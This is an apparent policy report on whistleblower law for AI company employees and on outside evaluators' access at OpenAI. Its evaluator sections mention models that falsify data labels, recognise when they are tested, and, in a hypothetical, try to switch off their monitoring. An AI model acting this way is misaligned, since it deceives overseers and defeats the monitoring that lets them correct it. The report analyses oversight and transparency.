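A company may be able to identify who wrote an anonymous report, and LawAI notes that the law doesn't expressly stop it from trying. If 30 people have seen a test result and only four of them are covered employees, an anonymous report about it has four likely authors. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but protection from retaliation requires "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger or violation exists. Somebody who is sincere but has little evidence could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no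 claim under SB 53.

SB 53's remedies for employees are stronger than its fines. An employee must first show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal or other punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway. A court can order a temporary halt to the retaliation if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred, and the order stays in force while the company appeals. An employee who wins can recover damages and legal fees. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in in less than 11 minutes.

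### New York and Illinois

New York took whistleblower protection out of its AI law. The bill before the legislature in May 2025 would have protected employees who reported substantial risks, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025). The version that takes effect on 1 January 2027, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no such section, but it does not change existing rights, which are broad in New York.

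Section 740 of New York's Labor Law (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*) protects employees, former employees and independent contractors in every industry from retaliation. They may report anything their employer does that they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. The danger need not threaten any particular number of people. They can report to almost any public body, including a member of Congress.

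The employee must normally tell a supervisor first and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem. The employee can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, if the company would probably destroy evidence, or if the supervisor already knows and won't act. The statute has no provision on NDAs, so a company might still threaten to sue an employee over a report even if it can't lawfully fire them for making it.

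Illinois combines the two approaches. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies California's definitions almost word for word. It requires an anonymous internal channel with the same monthly and quarterly updates that California already requires, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the channel as an advance on California. Unlike California's law, the Illinois act also lets covered employees report to the state's emergency management agency.

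SB 315 doesn't give anyone a right to sue under it, so an employee who suffers retaliation would have to use Illinois's general Whistleblower Act, which is broader. Since 2025, that act has protected any employee who tells a government agency about an activity they believe in good faith poses a "substantial and specific danger", even if they haven't told a supervisor first. The remedies in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0867* include reinstatement, back pay and a $10,000 penalty that the employer pays to the employee. For whistleblowers, SB 315 mainly adds the anonymous channel and a ban on contracts that would silence covered employees.

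### Europe and the federal bill

The European Union's Whistleblowing Directive of 2019 protects people who report suspected breaches of EU law. Transformer notes that the EU's AI Act adds specific protection for people who work with AI companies. In late 2025, the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees the most capable models, opened a tool they can use to report concerns securely. LawAI observes that the directive, unlike California's law, can protect a whistleblower's family. Such protection would matter in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

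The United States has no federal whistleblower law for AI companies. The leading proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Charles Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced in May of that year. It would cover current and former employees and contractors of any employer, whatever the size of its models. It would protect reports to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress or someone with authority inside the company.

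The bill would protect employees who report violations of federal law, security flaws that could let somebody steal an advanced system, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. No contract could waive these rights. Employees would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could take the case to a federal jury if there was no final decision within 180 days. Those who won would get their jobs back, with double back pay.

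In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered its best chance of reaching a vote. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections. None of these had become law by late August 2026, and any bill Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

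AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) proposes changing the bill before it passes so that it forbids employers to impede a report at all, as the SEC's Rule 21F-17 does. The current text makes a waiver unenforceable but doesn't penalise a company for writing one, and an employee who reads a frightening clause may not know it is void. AIWI also wants courts to be able to halt retaliation early, on reasonable cause, instead of compensating the employee after they have won.

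A federal law would also matter because the state AI laws could be overturned. The San Francisco Public Press reports that in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to challenge state AI regulations in court. The general whistleblower laws of New York and Illinois are probably safer, since they are not about AI.

| Law | Who it protects | What they may report | To whom | Does it override an NDA? | Remedy |
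|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Covered employees | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Attorney General, federal authorities, superiors, covered colleagues who can investigate | Yes | Damages, court orders, legal fees |
| California, general law | All employees | Any suspected breach of law | Government agencies, superiors, colleagues who can investigate | Bars company policies against reporting; SB 53 extends this to contracts for covered employees | Much the same as SB 53 |
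| New York, general law (the RAISE Act adds nothing) | Employees, former employees, independent contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger | Usually a supervisor first, then almost any public body | No provision | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees, sometimes punitive damages |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Covered employees | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, plus the state emergency agency | Yes | Through the general law |
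| Illinois, general law | Employees and some contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger | Government agencies, supervisors, officers, directors | For covered employees, through SB 315 | Reinstatement, back pay, damages, $10,000 penalty |
| EU directive and AI Act | Workers, including contractors | Breaches of EU law | Company channels, national authorities, the AI Office | Yes, if the report meets the directive's conditions | Depends on national law |
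| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees and contractors, current and former | A breach of federal law, a security flaw, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, superiors, colleagues who can act | Yes | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal fees |

### An engineer sees a dangerous test result

Suppose an engineer outside the safety team, who maintains the computers used for training, comes across test results for an unreleased model. In the test, people with some training in biology designed a much more workable biological weapon with the model's help than without it. The company has broken none of its published rules. It ran the test it had promised, limited access to the model, and is still deciding whether to release it. The engineer thinks the precautions are far too weak and wants to tell the government.

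In California, where most of these engineers work, the danger probably qualifies under SB 53. The law lists expert-level help with a biological weapon, and such a weapon could easily kill more than 50 people, which would meet the law's threshold. The company could reply that a model kept under security poses no "specific and substantial" danger yet, but SB 53 covers risks from storing a model, and a thief could get past the security.

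The bigger problem is that the engineer may not be a covered employee. Somebody who keeps training computers running is probably not responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, unless the work includes protecting the model from theft. An engineer who isn't covered has only the general law, which requires a suspected violation. Without one, the company could dismiss the engineer for writing to the Attorney General, and neither statute would clearly forbid it. Judges in many states also forbid dismissals that violate a clear public policy, but LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* warns that even a lawyer often can't predict whether this will help.

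The engineer could take the results to a colleague on the safety team who is a covered employee, and that colleague could then report the same danger to the Attorney General with full protection. The engineer could also check whether the company has broken the law even if it followed its own rules. For example, SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their risk assessments, and a misleading summary could be a violation that any employee may report. But an engineer outside the safety team is unlikely to know what the company told the state.

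The engineer would be much better off in New York, where a reasonable belief in a substantial and specific danger is enough, whatever the engineer's job. The engineer would first have to tell a supervisor and allow reasonable time for a response, unless an exception applied. In Illinois, the general law would let the engineer go straight to a government agency. SB 315 would not help directly, since it uses California's definition of a covered employee, and its ban on contracts that silence employees would not apply. But the general law treats some actions outside employment as retaliation if they would deter a reasonable worker from reporting, and a lawsuit over the NDA might count.

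If the engineer worked in an EU office, they would need to suspect a breach of EU law. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so precautions that are plainly too weak could be a breach even if they match the company's published rules. But the act's duties depend mostly on a model being placed on the European market. If the company uses the model only inside its American offices, the engineer may have nothing to report.

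The federal bill would protect the engineer anywhere in the United States, but perhaps not right away. Its text is slightly narrower than Sayidali and colleagues' description of it as protecting people who disclose a danger, because the engineer must reasonably believe that the company has failed to respond appropriately. That is hard to show while managers are still deciding what to do, but much easier if the engineer has raised the problem and the managers have decided to go ahead anyway.

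The bill also protects only a "lawful act" of providing information. The trade-secret immunity covers only reports of suspected violations of law, so a company could argue that disclosing a trade secret to report a danger that breaks no law was not lawful, and so not protected. A court would probably reject this argument because accepting it would defeat much of the bill's purpose, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to the bill.

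If the model instead helps to design conventional bombs, employees' protection changes little in New York and Illinois. In California, even a member of the safety team could lose it, because expert-level help counts as a catastrophic risk only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Did late amendments gut SB 53?

Early drafts of SB 53 protected all employees, contractors and board members. Between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the law passed, amendments replaced dozens of lines and introduced the narrow definition of a covered employee. The San Francisco Public Press could not establish who had asked for the changes. The bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, said he could not recall the details, and the legislature released no direct correspondence with him. Two early supporters, the whistleblower group The Signals Network and the campaign group Oakland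 Privacy, said they were disappointed with the result.

The criticism about who is protected is largely right. Governor Gavin Newsom's expert panel had recommended protecting contractors and outside parties as well as all employees, and federal laws on aviation, cars and railways already protect contractors. SB 53 leaves contractors out, even though AI companies often hire them to test models. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* suggests that a good lawyer might be able to argue that the law covers some contractors, but few would want to be the first to test that in court. The Public Press goes too far, however, when its comparison table lists only "an employee in a narrow safety role" as protected, because any employee may report a violation of law, including SB 53.

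The statute protects covered employees who report a danger from a foreseeable risk, even if nothing has happened yet. The newspaper also reports that employees generally have protection only after somebody has been hurt, which is incorrect. That mistake seems to come from the list of critical safety incidents, most of which involve actual harm, but the list only helps to define which employees are covered. Wiener was right when he told the paper that he thought the law applied before or after harm.

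Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy objected that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The law requires reasonable cause for belief, a much lower standard than proof. Still, an employee who must estimate whether an accident would hurt 30 people or 60 may well stay silent.

LawAI's main complaint is that the law doesn't cover serious risks that involve no violation, and its text supports this. A criminal who directs a model to shut down a hospital network does not create a catastrophic risk under SB 53, however many patients die, because a human directs the attack. A model that harms hundreds of people one at a time doesn't create one either, because the harm must come from a single incident. LawAI's remark that a risk of 49 deaths would not be enough is slightly inaccurate, because the law counts deaths and serious injuries together, so 49 deaths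 and two serious injuries would pass the threshold.

Some of LawAI's earlier criticism no longer applies, because it addressed a draft that set the threshold at 100 people and barred silencing policies without mentioning contracts. The final law lowered the threshold to 50 and explicitly included contracts. But lawmakers also removed the draft's coverage of contractors and unpaid advisers, which LawAI had called "close to ideal". The engineer in the example would have been better off under the draft.

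The simplest fix would be to protect any worker at a frontier company who reports a substantial and specific danger to a designated office. Illinois already gives employees in every industry nearly the same protection and lets them report to any government agency.

### Trade secrets and mistaken reports

The companies' fear of losing trade secrets to supposed whistleblowers also came up in the debate over SB 53. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that wider protection would lead more people to abuse it, and that his group took that fear seriously.

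This is a good argument for limiting who may receive a report but a weaker one for limiting who may make one, because a report to the Attorney General helps a competitor only if it leaks. Safety staff, whom SB 53 protects, also often know more valuable secrets than the colleagues it doesn't protect. The federal bill limits the recipients instead, which Bullock and Arnold consider sensible.

The concern that reports may be mistaken is harder to dismiss. The engineer in the example might not know that testers had used a version without safeguards, or that the safety team had already tightened security because of the results. LawAI sees an advantage in SB 53 protecting the employees who are best placed to judge a risk. But those employees may also have designed the precautions, and people don't always notice the flaws in their own work.

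The laws require only a reasonable or good-faith belief, because an employee who had to be certain would usually wait too long. As a result, officials must investigate some false alarms. If one report in 20 is right and each takes an investigator two weeks, investigators work 40 weeks for each real danger they find. That would be worthwhile if the danger could kill 50 people, but only if the investigator can recognise the correct report. New York's rule about telling a supervisor first would catch some of the mistakes, but it also warns a dishonest company that a complaint is coming.

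### Can regulators judge and guard what they receive?

Whistleblowers can be very useful to a regulator that has investigators and laws to enforce. Bullock and Arnold report that the SEC has awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012. But LawAI writes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene on AI unless somebody has broken the law, and that the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives AI companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change what it is doing. No federal agency has established that it is responsible for such risks either. A safety researcher could therefore report the weapon results with full protection and find that nobody has the authority to act on them.

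Such a report is still useful because officials can question the company, warn other agencies or ask for new powers. The public should also learn a little, since the Attorney General must begin publishing annual summaries of whistleblower reports by January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. But LawAI is right that the state needs people who can evaluate a model; otherwise it will depend on the company to explain what the employee's evidence means.

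Officials must also keep the report secure. A full record of the weapon test could include the instructions the model produced, and a hotline for ordinary workplace complaints is a poor place to send them. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, but LawAI notes that the law doesn't require the Attorney General to keep the report or its author's identity confidential.

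Illinois's SB 315 seems to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts from public-records requests any covered employee's report "made under Section 30", but the whistleblower provisions are in Section 20, and Section 30 concerns companies' other legal duties. Other exemptions may well keep such reports private, and a court might read the number as a slip. Until the legislature corrects the mistake, employees have another reason to leave dangerous details out of their reports.

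## Telling outside evaluators

Outside evaluators have technical knowledge that many regulators lack, but they can't order a company to do anything. They usually work with the company's consent, so an employee can sometimes tell them about an unreleased model without leaking. An employee who tells them more than the company allows is in a weak legal position, because American whistleblower laws mostly protect reports to officials and superiors.

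### What tests on a finished model miss

Until recently, evaluators often tested a model only shortly before its release, when training was almost over. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against the people who build them, thinks this is too late. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught it.

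Apollo agrees with METR that a model can do harm before its release, and adds that the danger depends partly on things outside the model, such as whether the company monitors everywhere the model runs and how staff respond to alarms. Models also increasingly detect when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real work.

Apollo ran into this problem with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Apollo had a nearly finished version for three days, and for two of them could read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but in 41–51% of samples it wrote that it might be in a test. According to Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*, the low rates are therefore not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

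Employees can give outside evaluators some of the information they lack. They have watched the model for weeks on real work, which looks less like a test, and they know which training run went wrong and which alarms their colleagues have learned to ignore. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says that employees "help you find your blind spots", as quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If employees mention an incident, evaluators can ask for records they would not have known to request.

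### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The newspaper later named the researchers as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

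Korbak worked on monitorability, which is how well people can tell what a model is doing by reading its chain of thought. He had looked into why monitorability got worse in Astra and similar models. He was also OpenAI's technical contact for METR while METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, so explaining the company's systems to outsiders was part of his job.

Balesni helped found Apollo Research in 2023. At OpenAI he tested models for misaligned behaviour, took part in the Hugging Face investigation and worked with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before co-leading OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

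OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. It also said it had found a pattern of misconduct. On 9 October it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", Chan reports.

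The researchers had by then written to three bodies with responsibility for safety at OpenAI, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote that they did not believe they had gone beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. Their explanations differ a good deal:

- Korbak tried to follow the company's policies as they stood, but nobody had run such an investigation before and OpenAI was still working out the rules. He had to communicate closely with the outside investigators to build trust.
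- Balesni was working with other companies in coordination with board members and senior executives. He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before he shared them.
- Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting. She asked for its removal when she no longer needed it, but the IT department failed to act. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

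Two of the three dismissed researchers, Korbak and Balesni, say that OpenAI gave their outside contacts as the reason. Korbak wrote on X that he was told it was because of how he had communicated with METR, but was given no details. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by Koch and two co-authors (2026), quotes Balesni as saying that OpenAI had lost trust in him for "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang's explanation has nothing to do with evaluators, so it is probably too simple to say that all three were dismissed for talking to outsiders.

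The three also denied being the source of an article in The Information about new model designs that are harder to monitor. They said the article had undermined their work. There were rumours about a board-level memo that somebody had shared, but OpenAI had never raised it with them.

By mid-October, OpenAI had not said publicly what information the researchers had shared, who had received it or which rule each researcher had broken. The researchers had not published the messages and documents either, which might break their confidentiality agreements. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Korbak gave METR a harmless explanation or a valuable training secret.

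OpenAI may have good reasons to say little. Employers rarely discuss individual dismissals, and describing the information could disclose it again. But OpenAI says the researchers violated "clear policies", while they say the policies for the investigation were still in development. The company could settle that part of the dispute without revealing any secrets by publishing the rules that applied at the time.

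Koch and his co-authors complain that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then dismissed people for allegedly doing so. This is a little unfair, because a company that agrees to share information with evaluators has not given every employee permission to share whatever seems useful. The complaint is stronger in Korbak's case, since talking to METR was his job. Even if OpenAI was right about him, the next person in that job can't learn from its statements what Korbak should have done differently.

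Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes more broadly that for now AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That is slightly too strong, because Koch and his co-authors describe at least one incident involving OpenAI's models that the company kept quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

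OpenAI had previously dismissed a safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, after he had contact with outsiders. Until April 2024, he worked on its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June that he had written a document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence, and had sent it to three outside researchers for comments. He said he had checked it for sensitive material first, and that sharing ideas this way was normal at the company.

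He said that when he asked what in the document was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He thought the company's leaders had said much the same in public. He also said OpenAI had earlier warned him for sending board members a memo about its poor security, and later told him the memo was why it was dismissing him rather than warning him again. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised, including those he took to the board, led to his departure.

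Aschenbrenner and Balesni both say they removed sensitive details before sharing anything. This is weak protection, because the author and the company can disagree about what is sensitive, and the company decides who keeps their job. A forecast of when a technology will arrive may seem like common knowledge to a researcher who talks about it every day, but a company could see it as disclosing its plans.

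Korbak's situation was different because OpenAI itself had brought in METR, so he was speaking to people the company had already decided to trust. Aschenbrenner chose his own readers and decided for himself that they could be trusted. The dispute over Korbak seems to be about how much he could tell METR, or in what way. An employee in either position would be safer with written approval for the particular document or topic from somebody with the authority to give it, because general encouragement to work with outsiders gives much less protection after something has gone wrong.

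### The pledges of September and the agreements of November

According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leaders of frontier AI companies called in September 2026 for a more careful pace of development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. These are outside evaluators whose staff work inside the company with access to its internal systems. Anthropic pledged to give them the access an employee would have. On 12 September, Sam Altman called "employee-like access" a great idea and promised it at OpenAI too.

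About two weeks later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which major AI developers made four commitments to the Trump administration, including one to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", which suggests that no court will enforce them. As Koch and his co-authors describe the accord, a company could comply with it while giving evaluators much less than Altman had promised. OpenAI dismissed the three researchers two days after Brockman signed.

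In their letter, the researchers worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR or to give evaluators much narrower access. OpenAI kept working with METR, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it published on 16 November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo, the nonprofit research lab Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models.

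| Evaluator | What it examines | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), including what OpenAI's own tests missed | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, is planned |
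| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with one public report |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers and publishes some findings |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI chose credible partners and credits it for doing so voluntarily. But he points out that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge, which looks to him like a retreat. He also thinks Goodfire's part resembles contract work. That work may well be useful, but probably only three of the four evaluators should count as sources of independent opinion on OpenAI.

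### How one fact could reach the public

Suppose an OpenAI engineer knows that an unreleased model, while doing ordinary work inside the company, tried to switch off the program that monitors it. A colleague fixed the problem and nobody wrote a report. The engineer wants to tell Apollo, and Apollo wants to hear about such incidents because one of the four claims it plans to check is that models have not attempted to subvert their safeguards during internal use.

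The engineer first has to be able to talk to Apollo, which is easy if OpenAI has approved the engineer in advance. NPR reports that if it hasn't, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An engineer without approval therefore can't raise the matter discreetly, and one who is afraid of their manager will probably give up at this point.

If the conversation takes place, Apollo knows about the incident but can't yet publish it. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo says it may publish information from employee discussions only if OpenAI formally confirms what the employee said (an "attestation") or Apollo can establish the finding independently.

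Apollo would probably look for its own evidence first. OpenAI has said it will provide monitoring systems and records of the behaviour they flagged. If those systems recorded the attempt, Apollo can cite the record instead of relying on the engineer's word. The engineer would still have helped a great deal, because Apollo might never have found one entry among so many without knowing it was there.

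If there is no record, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. This rule is sensible because the engineer may have misunderstood what happened or heard about it second-hand, and Apollo should not publish a serious accusation based on one remark. But asking also reveals to OpenAI that somebody has told Apollo about the incident, and as with an anonymous internal report, the company may be able to guess who.

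If OpenAI confirms the story, it can still ask Apollo to redact confidential information from the report, including the evidence behind a conclusion. It can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI might want to remove the model's name, the task it was doing and the method it used. Readers would still learn that an unreleased model had tried to disable its monitoring, which is what they most need to know. But the limit on redactions may not restrain OpenAI much. Nearly every embarrassing fact about an unreleased model is also confidential, so the company would seldom have to admit that embarrassment was the reason.

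If OpenAI refuses to confirm the story, Apollo may say that OpenAI refused and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions. Apollo insisted on these rights to describe the conditions of its work, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls them "meta-transparency" rights.

A refusal to confirm a statement is hard to interpret, since the statement might be false, true but secret, or something OpenAI couldn't check. If OpenAI confirms nine statements and refuses to confirm the tenth, readers will wonder about the tenth. If it refuses all ten and cites confidentiality each time, readers learn that the evaluation was not very open, but almost nothing about the statements.

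These rights are still a clear improvement on earlier terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval before they published anything. Unreleased models and their outputs were confidential under the contracts. The terms themselves were also confidential, so a tester could have had trouble explaining what it was not allowed to say.

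### Why Transluce's report will reach fewer people

Transluce can study at least one model that exists only inside OpenAI, and can read its raw chain of thought. But *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce has agreed not to publish results about internal-only models. If its staff saw the engineer's model attack the monitoring program, their public report would leave it out. Apollo could publish the same finding if it had proof.

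The Safety and Security Committee, however, will receive Transluce's findings without redactions. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release over safety concerns. For a danger that OpenAI can fix, a full report to people with that power might do more good than a redacted report to everybody else. But if the committee did nothing, the public would not know it had been warned.

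| Agreement | Can the evaluator publish a finding about an unreleased model? | Can it explain what is missing? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contracts published in 2025 | Only with OpenAI's written approval | The contract's own terms are confidential |
| Apollo at OpenAI, 2026 | Yes, after possible redactions; a finding that comes from an employee also needs attestation or independent proof | Yes, including that OpenAI refused an attestation |
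| Transluce at OpenAI, 2026 | No, if the model is internal-only | Yes, if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| METR at Anthropic, 2026 | Yes, after Anthropic removed non-public information | Yes |

Transluce's restriction matters most for models that OpenAI never releases. Under the 2025 contracts, a model stopped counting as non-public once the general public could use it, so an evaluator could wait for the release and ask again. If Transluce's agreement works the same way, a model that is never released will stay off limits.

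Transluce can request more access during the six weeks and will report which requests OpenAI approved or declined. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and to the committee. It takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, though OpenAI provides equipment and a place to work. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and can screen them for security or confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest.

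### Is this employee-like access?

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. An employee who could speak only to approved colleagues and could not read any messages would find it hard to do their job.

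OpenAI replies that it is giving evaluators deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Its spokesperson told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and OpenAI has a process for giving them statements about things they learn informally.

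The company has real security concerns, because each additional person with access to an unreleased model is another whose account an attacker can steal. In early December the Financial Times reported that Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems were highly vulnerable to hackers working for governments, according to a headline on EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

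Confidentiality is harder to maintain with evaluators than with employees, because evaluators also work with competitors. Apollo assessed models from Google DeepMind and Meta in 2026, and METR had only just finished eleven weeks at Anthropic. An evaluator who learns how OpenAI trains its models in December will still know it when visiting a rival in the spring. OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. These should help, but they work better for people who change jobs than for organisations whose business is examining competing companies.

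The promise of "employee-like" access was also vague from the start. OpenAI's staff can see only the projects they are cleared for, so an evaluator who could see everything would have more access than most employees.

These concerns justify limits on what evaluators publish and which projects they see, but they are much weaker reasons to control whom evaluators talk to about a project they are already examining. OpenAI has agreed to let outsiders study unreleased models and read the models' private reasoning. A conversation with an engineer about the same models seems unlikely to be much riskier. OpenAI could answer that an engineer might discuss projects the evaluator isn't cleared for, and that it needs to know what evaluators have learned. It could address both problems by giving staff written rules about which subjects they may discuss, and by asking evaluators to record the subjects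 covered but not the employees' names.

Slack probably contains legal advice, customers' information and gossip about colleagues, so a company has a stronger case for refusing evaluators access to the whole system than for keeping them out of the channels where people discuss the training run under evaluation.

Employees on an approved list at least know that the company wants them to talk, whereas Korbak says he had to work out what was allowed while the rules were still changing. But the list only covers who may speak. The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and staff would also need to know how much they may say.

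### The dispute over Apollo's access

Less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the agreements, Apollo publicly complained about its access. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes reports that Apollo had already said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

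Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). He was also disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking. Nightingale sided with Apollo in a memo, arguing that the access was less than OpenAI had announced in November and too little to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to check.

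Chen's point about "initial access" is partly fair. OpenAI had announced that Apollo would work in two stages, so starting with narrow access doesn't necessarily break the agreement. But Apollo has only four months, and it can't test claims about internal use by looking at part of one model's training. As of 5 December, the talks were continuing.

The complaint suggests that the right to speak about restrictions is useful, because outsiders heard about this one while OpenAI still had time to change it. Using that right can also be risky. Apollo needs OpenAI's cooperation for every further request, and OpenAI may not invite back an evaluator that annoys it. But a complaint can hurt OpenAI too. Faisal writes that the company has resisted government-led oversight partly by arguing that outside organisations such as Apollo can do the checking, and that argument becomes harder to make if Apollo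 says it can't do it.

If OpenAI keeps to the narrow scope, the engineer who saw a model attack its monitoring program has less reason to tell Apollo. Apollo could not search the records of internal use for proof, so it could publish the engineer's account only if OpenAI agreed to confirm it.

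## Speaking to the press and the public

Employees who doubt that the company, a regulator or an evaluator will act can go public, either through a journalist or under their own names. This is the least protected option, because an American company can usually fire them even for criticism that reveals nothing confidential. Employees who have issued warnings under their own names have mostly given opinions without disclosing their evidence.

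### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, less than three weeks after Vox exposed OpenAI's exit agreements, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They argued that as long as governments did not oversee the companies effectively, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies accountable. Eleven of the 13 worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two had links to Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

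The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. Don't ban criticism about risks, and don't punish it by interfering with equity that people have already earned.
2. Give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Let staff raise concerns with the public as well, provided they protect trade secrets.
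4. Don't retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

They attached a condition to the request about confidential information: employees should never release it unnecessarily, and once an adequate anonymous process existed, they should use that first. Until then, employees should remain free to go to the public.

Companies have relaxed their limits on criticism more than their other limits on what employees can say. OpenAI and Anthropic both dropped their standard non-disparagement clauses in 2024. Google DeepMind was much slower. In November 2026 its staff protested against clauses that restrict criticism for life, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Many had to sign them to be hired, as 24 Канал's *Працівники Google кажуть, що їм заборонили розповідати правду про ШІ* (2026) reports, so they could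 not keep their freedom to criticize by turning down a payment. Google has changed the contracts for new staff and says it does not apply the restriction to people who have left. If that is true, Google would lose little by releasing everybody from the restriction in writing.

Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, in a case described in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025). A British member of parliament said she faced a $50,000 fine each time she broke an order Meta had obtained to stop her disparaging the company. Meta replied that she had signed the agreement voluntarily.

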